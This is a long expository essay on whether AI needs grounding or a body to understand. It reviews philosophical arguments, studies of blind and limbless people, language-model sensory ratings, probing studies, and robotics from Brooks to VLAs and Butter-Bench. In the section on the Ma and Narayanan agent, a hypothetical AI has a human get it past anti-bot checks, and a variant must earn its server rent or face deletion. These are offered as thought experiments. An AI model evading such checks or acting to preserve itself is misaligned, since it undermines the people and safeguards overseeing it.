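The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the worry about meaning its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how someone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry would explain unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant. Harnad argued that a program that handles symbols only by their shapes is in the same position, and that its output means something to the people who read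 it but not to the program. He proposed connecting some of the symbols to what the system senses.

Few symbols would need this. In a later blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad reports that he and his colleagues analysed dictionaries and found that someone who already knew roughly 1,000 words could learn all the rest from definitions. That person would have to learn the first 1,000 some other way.

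Thirty years after Harnad's paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told a story about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one castaway will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that castaway's place. It handles small talk well. But when the other castaway describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply followed similar messages before. It can't help when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks.

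Bender and Koller wanted to show that no system can learn meaning from form alone, where form is the marks, sounds or bytes of a language. They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things a speaker might intend to communicate, and M contains each pair (*e*, *i*) in which *e* can be used to convey *i*. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. The octopus has observed many expressions but no intentions, so it cannot learn from its data which expressions go with which intentions, however long it listens.

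Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus's replies would eventually reveal its lack of understanding, but this prediction has held up poorly for language models. In 2019 they told GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, about the bear and the sticks, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023 language models were often giving plausible answers to questions like the catapult one. Bender and Koller had reasoned that because people always have new things to say, an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a model that helps prove a previously unproved theorem cannot be reciting a memorised reply.

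The claim about meaning could be true even if the prediction is false. In the slides for his original lecture, *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), Chalmers answers the claim by arguing that text can be good evidence of what its words mean, even though it doesn't logically determine their meaning. Suppose a model reads a huge number of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how to get from 8th Street to City Hall (three stops downtown on the N, R or W). The most efficient way to predict the answers is to work out which stations lie on which lines and in what order. The model would then have a map, though it might equally fit another network with the same layout.

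Translation gives this reply some support. Bender and Koller considered models trained on separate texts in two languages, with no matching translations. They granted that if such models came to translate as well as models trained on matched pairs, either their own conclusion was in trouble or accurate translation did not require understanding. Chalmers thinks language models trained this way have since translated well. Those who deny that the octopus understands can choose the second explanation, but they then have to admit that understanding is unnecessary for one more task that people had thought required it.

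The argument also covers fewer systems than it did in 2020. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text. They accept that photographs paired with text could supply some meaning, and that the tests programmers write to specify a program's output perhaps could too. Developers now train most leading models on images, human ratings and the results of running code, so these models could have learned some meaning even if the argument is correct.

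### Borrowed grounding

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière tried to explain how a model that has only read text could have internal states that are about things in the world. They found that people use "grounding" in five senses. It can mean connecting a word to the thing it refers to, to sensations and movements, to other words, to what two speakers both take for granted, or to a store of facts. Only the first solves the problem that a dictionary defines words using only other words, because the other four connect one representation to another.

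That applies even to sensations, as they illustrate with an imaginary brain implant, the "sensorigraph". It records everything that millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of a recording, just as they would train a language model to predict the next word. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick. Yet it would never have encountered a football, only data from other people's lives. A critic who objects that a language model gets everything second-hand should object to this network too.

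Coelho Mollo and Millière think second-hand contact with the world can be enough. The final version of their paper, published in February 2026, sets two conditions. The internal state must carry information about something in the world, even if only through a long chain of causes. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, but their words still refer to it because the chain leads back to someone who has. The state must also have survived training *because* it carries that information, which gives it a function and so makes it possible for it to be wrong. When developers reward a model for true answers, they favour states that track the facts. A body is neither necessary nor sufficient on this account. Attaching a language model to a robot adds nothing if engineers never train the model on the results of the robot's actions.

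The condition about training is the doubtful one. Human raters reward answers they believe, so when they share a mistake, they favour a state in the model that tracks the mistake. One could say that such a model's function is to match opinion. Rewards from a program that checks the answer avoid this problem, but they are most common in mathematics and coding, where contact with the outside world matters least. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

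Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of reference is right, it doesn't show that models understand anything, and they don't claim that it does. They give the example of certain brain cells that represent edges in what a person sees, though nobody thinks the cells understand edges. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. Showing that models can refer to things would remove one reason for denying that they understand, without giving a reason to think that they do.

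Harnad was not persuaded. In *Vector Grounding?* he agrees that most words can get their meaning from other words, but not all. A person who has never seen uranium can learn about it through words like "heavy" and "metal" because they have handled heavy things and metal ones. Someone blind from birth learns about the visual world in the same way, building on what they can touch and hear. A language model has no sensory experience of its own to build on. In *Language writ large* (2025) Harnad still describes the meaning that comes from words as parasitic on direct contact with things.

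Harnad has a point about the uranium example, which shows that a speaker can borrow many words but not that a speaker can borrow all of them. But he and his opponents are asking for different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know whether a model's states refer to uranium, and a chain through other people can secure that. Harnad wants the words to mean something *to the model*, which he thinks requires it to recognise and handle enough things for itself. He concedes that it is unclear how many senses or what kind of body this would take, so it is hard to say whether a model that can recognise an apple in a photograph but not pick one up has begun to meet his requirement.

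All sides can agree that language models depend on people with bodies. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), if models have any grounding, it is because people's use of words to refer to things has left traces in language. Classicists depend on the ancient Romans in a similar way. Without the Romans there would be no Latin to learn, but a good classicist knows Latin without having learned it from a Roman. Likewise, a language model could not have existed before there were writers, but that does not prevent one from existing now.

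In a world where nothing had ever had a body, there would be no text to learn from and no engineers to build computers. AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, but people supplied the rules and the computers it ran on. A pure thinker would not need to borrow anything, but Chalmers does not explain how one could arise in such a world. Borrowed grounding is a strong reason to think that a mind like a language model could not have been the first mind, but it does not show that every mind needs its own body.

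### An agent that earns money online

Borrowing would matter less if software could get some grounding for itself. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (January 2026), Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan argued that it can do so by acting in a digital environment with consistent rules. They collected five published definitions of intelligence and identified four properties that together would satisfy all of them: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argued that software can have each of these without a body.

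Motivation requires a way to rank situations as better or worse. A program that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, but a person or a digital environment can supply one. Animals are motivated to survive, which Ma and Narayanan regard as just a difficult, long-running goal in a demanding environment. Prediction needs neither a body nor grounding, as language models showed by passing the Turing test. To understand causes, a system has to act and observe what changes, which a program does when it calls a software tool and reads the result. Learning from experience combines a ranking of situations with a method for reaching better ones, and programs have long learned games such as chess and Go this way.

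Four different programs could each have one of the properties without any single program having all four. Ma and Narayanan therefore imagine a single agent, an advanced language model that runs on a server, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and uses the internet. One cooperative human sets its goals, answers its questions and carries out direct instructions, but contributes no ideas. The human tells the agent to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent might sell code fixes or data processing, or build small programs and charge for access. It finds websites where it can sell its work, and has the human transfer money, verify an identity or get past checks meant to keep bots out. It then compares the returns, expands the work that makes money and tries something new.

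The human's part is a smaller problem than it looks, because getting past a bot check depends more on being a legal person with a bank account than on intelligence, and the rule about ideas leaves the thinking to the agent. A more serious weakness is that Ma and Narayanan assume the agent's success. They suppose that someone has implemented it "optimally" and that computing power and energy cost almost nothing. A reader who doubts that software could learn from months of setbacks in business will doubt that this agent could exist. The example illustrates what intelligence without a body would look like, but finding out whether it is feasible would require real agents.

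Much also depends on the definition of intelligence, as Ma and Narayanan acknowledge. AlphaZero arguably has all four properties within chess: it has a goal, predicts good moves, changes the board by acting and learns from its games. If that makes it intelligent, the definition is too weak for us to learn much from it about general intelligence. If it doesn't, because chess is too simple an environment, then breadth is a fifth requirement, and the argument for the four does not establish that software can meet it. The definition may also be too strict. Chalmers's pure thinker can prove theorems but fails Ma and Narayanan's test because it has no environment to act in. They say that intelligence requires grounding, but they show only that their four properties are *enough* to satisfy the five definitions. A system without all four might still satisfy one of those definitions.

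They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise *first* from embodiment, because it is so hard to build a digital environment as rich and consistent as the physical world. They add that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. This is consistent with their thesis, since the easiest route need not be the only one. But it fits badly with their own example, the internet, which is already a rich environment that nobody has to build. Events since January have not supported the concession either, at least for cognitive work. The systems that now lead in mathematics and programming were trained on text, images and computer tasks, not through robots. The concession may still prove right for physical skill, which their definition leaves out.

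### The case that a mind needs a body

Alex McKeown defends the opposite view in *Does a Mind Need a Body?* (2021), a published debate with Lawrence. He argues that everything that exists is physical, so every mind must have a physical basis, and that because bodies are physical, a mind needs a body. The last step does not follow, because other things, such as servers, are physical too. McKeown acknowledges this difficulty and replies that the idea of a body may widen as technology changes. But if a server counts as a body, every program has one, and the claim no longer rules anything out. McKeown also says that the idea of a mind with no interface to the outside world is incoherent. That would exclude the pure thinker but not a language model, which receives and produces text.

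A better case starts from what living things need. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that living is itself a process of cognition, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio tied reason to how the body regulates itself. An animal has to keep its temperature, water and energy within limits or it dies, so food is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. On this view, meaning begins with what matters to the creature, and words come much later. Nothing matters to a language model in this way. It may track the facts about water perfectly, but it doesn't need water. Developers decide which of its answers count as right, and a wrong answer does it no harm.

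The argument from survival explains what Harnad's critics leave out when they settle for reference, and it doesn't depend on predicting that models will fail at some task. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is only a hard goal, but this overlooks that an animal must stay alive to have any goals at all. Their imaginary agent suggests a better reply. Suppose the agent must earn enough each month to rent its server, or its owner will delete it. It then has to work to stay in existence, and some events help or threaten its survival, yet it has no body. A defender of embodiment could answer that a deleted program can be restored from a backup, or that the agent would not *feel* the threat. The first answer makes mortality the requirement, and a program with no backups would meet it. The second requires consciousness, which may or may not need a body and which most definitions of general intelligence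 leave out.

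## What people and language models know of things they cannot sense or do

Researchers can test some of the arguments about grounding. If people draw on the experience of kicking to understand "kick", and of seeing to understand "sparkle", anyone who lacks that experience should know less about what the word means. Some people are born without arms or sight, and a language model trained only on text has never moved or seen anything. Psychologists have tested what these people, and more recently language models, know about the experience they lack.

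### People born without arms or with one hand

When one person watches another wave, some of the brain areas the watcher would use to wave also become active. Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed that people understand actions through this inner copying. They based the idea on mirror neurons, cells in macaque monkeys' brains that fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees the same action. On this theory, a watcher recognises a wave by knowing what they would be doing if they made the same movement. Someone who has never had arms should therefore find arm movements harder to recognise, because they can't copy them in this way.

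In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) compared eight people born with missing or severely shortened arms with 27 people with typical limbs. Everyone watched an actress mime 20 arm actions, such as playing a guitar. Each mime was shown in clips that lengthened in 14 steps from a third of a second to about two and a half seconds, and participants tried to name the action after each clip. The eight did at least as well as the controls, needing a median of 4.3 steps compared with 4.7.

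They had more trouble when the researchers reduced an actor to 12 moving points of light at joints such as the elbows, wrists and knees. Each participant tried to name 20 arm actions, such as fishing, and 20 actions that mostly involve the legs, such as walking backwards. The controls named a median of 14 arm actions and 17 leg actions, compared with 10 and 18 for seven of the eight people born without arms. The eighth, who was also born without legs, did worse than the controls on both kinds. When an actor mimed the same 20 arm actions in ordinary video, the eight made one mistake between them, so the actions themselves were not the problem.

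Vannuscorps and Caramazza had reached a different conclusion in an earlier study of five of these people. Three had more trouble with arm actions than with leg actions, compared with the controls. The other two were slightly better at arm actions, which seemed to show that eyesight alone was enough even when there was very little to see. A reanalysis showed that about 30% of people with typical limbs have a larger advantage for arm actions than those two, who might have done even better if they had been born with arms. The researchers recruited three more people, and the larger group clearly had difficulty with arm actions.

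They now think that people recognise familiar movements by sight and fall back on mentally copying them when the view is poor. Copying may help a watcher remember a movement long enough to identify it. People born without arms are also worse at remembering a hand posture for a few seconds, which fits this explanation.

The group was small and mixed. Only three of the eight had no part of either arm, and one had working hands attached just below the shoulders. Some of them knew what it is like to move a hand, so their success with the mimes is slightly weaker evidence. People also don't see figures made of dots in daily life, though Vannuscorps and Caramazza expect copying to help with other difficult views, such as a partly hidden movement.

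The effect of being born with one hand is subtler. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, showed photographs of hands in easy and awkward postures to 17 people born with one hand, 16 people who had lost a hand or arm, and 21 people with two hands. Participants said as fast as they could whether each hand was a left or a right. The three groups were about equally accurate overall. But when those born with one hand were unsure, they tended to guess the missing hand, so they made more mistakes on pictures of the hand they had than of the one they lacked.

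Maimon-Mor and colleagues suggest that people with two hands mentally try out the posture with both at once and answer with whichever fits first. A person born with one hand can try only that one, and answers "the other" if it doesn't fit in time. A computer simulation of this process reproduced the pattern of errors, although the researchers had adjusted its settings to match their data. The amputees provide more direct evidence. Most could still feel themselves moving the missing hand, and those who could move this phantom hand faster also judged the pictures faster, with a correlation of 0.70 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Their age when they lost the hand made no clear difference.

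So the ability to move a hand seems to help people judge what they see, but they can manage without it. Ostarek and Bottini (2021) point out in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* that people born without arms have watched other people's arms all their lives, and may understand arm actions through what they have seen. A stricter test needs something people can experience through only one sense, such as colour.

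### People born blind

Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to rate how similar pairs of words were in meaning. Some were verbs for giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "glimmer", and others were verbs for looking, such as "stare". The two groups gave nearly the same ratings. Blind people may have learned these visual meanings from language, but Ostarek and Bottini offer another explanation. The ratings depended mostly on how intense the light is ("blaze" against "twinkle") and how steady it is ("glow" against "flicker"). Sounds also vary in both ways, so a blind person might understand these verbs through hearing.

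Colour is harder to translate into another sense, but blind people still know a good deal about it. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, review the earlier research. Blind children start using colour words at about the same age as sighted children, and they know that objects can have colours but events cannot. Blind adults know that orange is more like yellow than like green. They are less sure about the colours of particular things. Connolly and colleagues found that all but a few blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but that blind participants did not use colour to sort these foods into groups.

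Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults know about the size, height, shape, skin texture and colour of animals. The groups agreed on a lot, but least about colour. On size, both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

This is surprising if blind people learn about appearances by remembering what others tell them, since "crows are black" is easy to say. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people rely more on reasoning. Someone who knows that birds have feathers and that a crow is a bird can work out that crows have feathers, but not that they are black. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, suggest that people may not mention colours often enough. Few writers state that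 strawberries are red, because their readers already know it. In support, they cite Lewis and colleagues, who found that statistics on which words occur near each other in written text predict people's judgments about animals' shapes better than their judgments about colours. Both explanations could be right.

Anceresi and colleagues also found signs that blind people make more use of such statistics than sighted people. They reanalysed an experiment in which 21 people blind from early childhood and 21 sighted people had to tell real Italian words from invented ones by ear. People recognise a word faster when other words are close to it in meaning, and this effect was stronger in the blind group. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the experiment needs repeating.

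Sight seems to make visual words easier to learn at first. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 toddlers born blind with 72 sighted toddlers, using checklists on which parents marked the words their child could say. The study matched the groups on vocabulary size and adjusted for age, because the blind children were older. The blind toddlers said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". Blind adults seem to have largely caught up, at least for verbs.

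Speed and colleagues ran an experiment using a method that researchers have also applied to language models. They read 100 Dutch nouns to 17 people who had lost their sight early in life, most of them at birth, and to 17 sighted people. The participants rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience each thing through each of six senses. The blind group gave vision an average of 4.09 and the sighted group 4.36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The blind group rated touch higher than the sighted group did, at 3.35 against 2.74.

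The question was about *people*, not the participants themselves, because Speed and colleagues assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer 0 for vision every time. The ratings therefore show that blind people know how others experience a peacock, which is different from having the experience.

### How language models rate words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four language models rate 4,442 English words and compared their ratings with existing ones from more than 4,000 people. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. Of the 18 rating scales, seven covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, which are not directly about the senses or movement. Six covered the senses, such as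 how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

People don't agree perfectly about such things, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with a person about as well as two people agree with each other. They compared each of four models with people on each of 18 scales, making 72 comparisons.

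| Kind of scale | Comparisons in which the model did about as well as a person |
| --- | --- |
| Not about the senses or movement | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the senses and movement. It also improved on GPT-3.5 most where images should help. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that the correlation with human ratings of how visual a word is rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. For actions of the foot or leg, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. In the published version, how strongly a rating scale was linked to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across scales, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

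This suggests that training on images gave the models some knowledge that text had not. But GPT-4 surely differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and OpenAI has disclosed too little about either model for anyone to isolate the effect of the images, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

Newer results make the images look less important. A good enough model can evidently learn from text alone which things people see, hear, touch and taste. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. On the sensory scales, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.85 for GPT-5.4. Llama 3.1 70B, a text-only model, reached 0.73, but the version with 8 billion weights scored −0.16, worse than random guessing. Qwen3 8B, also text-only, scored 0.81, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a model of the same size from the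 same company that also takes images, scored 0.30.

The new models still do badly on movement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.12. The best score was 0.69, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B, and larger models had no consistent advantage. However, these scores come from one scale, a rating of how much a noun relates to one's own motion, so a model that misinterprets the question will score badly whatever it knows. Xu and colleagues, who used five scales for movement, suggest that the weakness may arise because people seldom describe their movements in words, much as they seldom mention that strawberries are red, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

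Many of the human ratings are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But if they were just repeating memorised ratings, they should have done as well on movement as on the senses.

Further training on human ratings can close some of the gap. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Although it can take images, its ratings of how visual each word is had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. The researchers trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 English words, then tested whether words that people rate alike also got similar ratings from the model. Its agreement with people on this measure rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

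Wu and colleagues also trained a copy on Dutch ratings, and its match with people on English words rose to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's English ratings of movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers. But a copy trained on sensory knowledge in a question-and-answer format improved very little at giving ratings. If training had given the models a better grasp of what things feel like, the format should have mattered less. Much of the gain probably came from learning how people use the scales.

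A rating task also gives the model a hint by naming the sense in question, so Chlapanis and colleagues ran a test without hints. They gave the models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each, and sorted the answers into types. The models mentioned feelings and other inner states, which people often mention, much less and gave more verbal associations. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.38, while the estimate for two groups of people was 0.97. Models did a little better with concrete nouns in another experiment, at 0.36 to 0.53 against 0.92 for people.

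Those human figures are hard to match because they compare the averages of whole groups. Running one model ten times, as the researchers did, is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. The 293 nouns were also translations, and the people had answered in German. A separate test with 235 other abstract words gave almost the same result, so the difference in language can't explain the whole gap. Training models to be assistants may explain part of it, since models that had only learned to predict text were somewhat closer to people.

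### Maps inside text-trained models

Ratings and lists are only a model's outputs. Pavlick (2023) argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that test performance is weak evidence of a system's underlying competence, and that researchers need to look at how the model represents things internally.

The best-known study of this kind used Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on millions of games, each written as a list of the squares played, with no rules and no picture of a board. The model learned to predict legal moves almost without error. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares.

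A probe can find information that the model never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers to match a board with one disc flipped. The model then predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. So it had learned to represent the board from the lists of moves, and it used that representation to make its predictions.

Models trained on ordinary text have maps too. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) showed that a simple formula could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the internal numbers that Llama 2 models produced for its name. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that text-only models represent colour words in a way that partly matches how people perceive colours. Chlapanis and colleagues found features in two Gemma 3 models that rose and fell with human ratings of sensory, emotional and social content. When they strengthened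 the sensory feature in one model, the model listed more sensory properties.

These results support Chalmers's suggestion that a model could learn the layout of a subway from text about journeys. Such a map captures how things relate to one another. The Othello model represents which squares hold black discs, but its training contained no information about what black looks like. Likewise, a model or a person born blind might place orange between red and yellow without knowing how orange looks.

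### From one missing sense to none

Ostarek and Bottini distinguish three possibilities: re-using the brain's systems for sensing and movement could be necessary for understanding, unnecessary but useful to those who can do it, or irrelevant. For particular limbs and senses, the evidence from people favours the second. People don't need arms to recognise someone playing the guitar, or sight to know that a glow is steadier than a flicker, but having arms or sight helps in some situations.

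This doesn't show that a mind could do without all of them. Everyone in these studies had a body and several working senses, and could use one kind of experience to make up for another. A blind person who hears that snow is white has felt snow, and someone without arms has seen people wave. Harnad could accept all these results, because he claims only that *some* words must connect to direct experience, and the participants had plenty of it.

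Text-only language models are closer to a mind with no senses than a person who lacks one sense is, because they have no other senses to rely on. Their success with sensory ratings is evidence against the view that a system must sense things itself to learn which things people see or taste. But they learned this from text written by people who could see and taste. The ratings also test only knowledge about experience. A model can know that coffee has a strong smell without knowing what coffee smells like.

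A poor match with people also doesn't mean that a model is unintelligent. In the test with abstract nouns, the tiny Qwen3 8B resembled people more closely than Claude Opus 4.6 did (0.37 against 0.26), though Claude is far more capable. A system can evidently prove theorems or write software without matching people closely on this test.

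## Robots as the road to intelligence, and language models put in charge of robots

Language models know less about movement than about anything else in tests of how they rate words. Some roboticists think that intelligence starts with movement. Since the 1980s they have argued that engineers should first build machines that can cope with an ordinary room, and that reasoning will come more easily afterwards. The leading AI companies instead built software that reasons first and have only recently put it in charge of robots, so there is now some evidence about both approaches.

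### Brooks's robots

In the early 1980s a typical mobile robot took a picture, built a map of the room, planned a route on it and then drove. If the vision program misplaced a chair, every later step went wrong. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, removed the central map and plan. His robots ran several simple control programs at once. Each program, which he called a layer, linked sensors to motors on its own.

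His first such robot, Allen, had three layers:

1. The bottom layer avoided collisions. A ring of sonar sensors measured the distance to nearby objects, and the program treated each object as a force pushing the robot away. It added up the forces to get a direction, and stopped the robot if something was straight ahead.
2. The middle layer made the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so it chose a random heading, adjusted it for the pushes from obstacles, and sent the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command.
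3. The top layer looked for a distant open space and steered towards it by overriding the random heading.

Brooks got each layer of control in his robot Allen working in a real room before he added the next. The lower layers kept running, so if the top layer failed, Allen still didn't hit walls. A later robot, Herbert, wandered around the MIT offices collecting empty drink cans. Herbert did not need to calculate exactly where a can was, because its hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between its fingers.

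Brooks set out the theory in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). AI researchers at the time would give a program a few facts about a room, such as that a person can sit or stand on a chair, and have it reason about how to reach some bananas on the ceiling. Brooks thought the researchers had done the hard part themselves by picking out the few facts that mattered. He also argued from evolution that life took some three billion years to produce insects and fish, whereas writing is only about five thousand years old. He concluded that sensing and moving well enough to survive is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do that.

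The time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor measure of how hard that ability is to engineer, since evolution was not directed toward abilities such as mathematics. Brooks's own robots did not progress from insect-like to human-like intelligence either. In 1993 he began work on Cog, a humanoid torso meant to learn somewhat as an infant does, but when the project ended about a decade later, Cog had nothing close to a child's abilities. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, credits him with the more modest and durable idea that a system's body and the feedback from its actions help determine what it can learn.

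### Why easy things are hard for machines

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the same kind of AI research two decades earlier, in "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" (1967) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). People rely on skills that they can't put into rules, such as how close to stand to a stranger. Dreyfus thought they can also see at once what matters in a situation because they have bodies and needs. A program that runs on explicit rules would need a rule for which facts matter, then another for when that rule applies, and so on without end.

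This was a strong objection to programs built from hand-written rules, but nobody writes the rules of a language model. Language models pick up unstated habits from examples, which is roughly what Dreyfus said a computer could not do, and they do it without a body.

In *Mind Children* (1988) the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, point out that few people could pass the American bar exam, as GPT-4 did, while billions get themselves food and shelter every day. They argue that most discerning researchers will not accept that a system has general intelligence until it has run a robot successfully for a long time in uncontrolled surroundings. Their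 claim is a prediction about what will persuade people, and the four academics who declared in *Nature* that existing systems are generally intelligent did not require them to run a robot first.

Moravec and Brooks both explained the paradox by evolution. Another explanation is that developers have trillions of words to train on but almost no record of the muscle commands people use to tie their shoes. If that is right, machines should get better at movement as engineers collect recordings of it.

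### The case for bodies today

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and that more text won't supply it. He often says that a house cat understands that world better than any language model does, and that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

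LeCun's alternative, which he described in 2022 and left Meta to pursue at a company of his own, is a *world model*. This is a network *P* that predicts what an action will do:

ŝₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is a summary of the situation at time *t*, aₜ is an action and ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted next situation. The summary leaves out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. To plan, the system tries sequences of actions in the model, scores the predicted situations by how far they are from the goal, and carries out the best sequence.

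The world models LeCun favors can learn mostly by watching, although his position is often taken as a case for robots. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while he still worked there, trained on more than a million hours of video and then on only about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had no data from. Tan and Jaiswal observe that LeCun's papers hardly mention embodiment as a requirement. He disagrees with the language-model companies about what software should learn from, but that doesn't settle whether it needs a body.

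In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. They reason that all the agreed examples of intelligence have bodies, and that human abilities evolved gradually from those of other animals. They also think an agent that explores and changes its surroundings gets rewards and punishments that mean something to it. Language models, by contrast, learn slowly in training and then stop, because using a model does not change its weights.

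The first reason again relies on a sample of one. Their definition of an embodied system also includes simulated ones, if they sense their surroundings, act on them and have a lasting identity. A program that spent years in a realistic virtual world could therefore qualify without a robot. They even allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body might make it "actual", but they don't say what test would distinguish the two.

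Chinese policy puts money behind a similar view. Many scientists and companies in the United States and Europe regard language models as the best route to AGI, while China is also backing intelligence that develops through interaction between brain, body and environment, according to *China's Embodied AI*, a December 2025 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. National and local governments support large innovation centres for embodied AI, linked to universities and technology firms. The policy is weak evidence that the theory is right, because China also wants robots for its factories and its companies are still working on language models. In July 2026, hundreds of humanoid robots boxed and made lattes at an AI conference in Shanghai, while Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was widely discussed online, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoids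 have bodies. They still need brains* (2026).

### How a robot turns an instruction into a movement

Many of the most advanced robots divide the work between two AI models. The first, the planner, is a language model that also takes images. If the task is to tidy the kitchen, it might output "put the cup in the sink" as the first step. The second, a vision-language-action model (VLA), then turns that step into movements.

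To train a VLA, people first steer robots by remote control through thousands of tasks while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and every movement. For a robot arm, a movement is often seven numbers: three for how far the hand travels, three for how it rotates and one for the gripper. Engineers then take a model already trained on text and images and train it to predict the recorded movement *a* from the images *o* and the instruction *l*. The penalty for a poor prediction is −log p(a | o, l), the same kind used to train language models to predict words. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, divided the range of each number into 256 steps and gave each step a token, so the model produced movements much as it produced text. Many newer VLAs produce a short stretch of smooth movement at a time.

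While the robot works, the VLA receives the latest images and outputs a movement several times a second. Ordinary control software converts the movements into motor commands. A VLA's mistakes tend to build up. If the hand drifts a centimetre off course, the camera shows a scene that may not be in any recording, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. Lorica (2026) notes in *I changed my mind about world models* that several VLAs performed poorly when researchers moved the objects or reworded the instructions.

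### Language models at the controls

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, October 2025) tests the planner alone. It put six language models in charge of a wheeled robot with a camera and no arms, and asked them to deliver butter in an office. The robot's base came from iRobot, the vacuum-cleaner company Brooks co-founded. The models needed no fine motor skill because they could give commands such as "drive", "rotate", "take a photo" or "go to this point on the map". They could also send messages to people. Each model tried the whole delivery and five parts of it, five times each. Three people who had not seen the building's layout or the tasks beforehand drove the robot through a web page with the same commands.

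| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of the six models | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the packages by the door | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pickup | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short legs | 40% | 20% | 100% |
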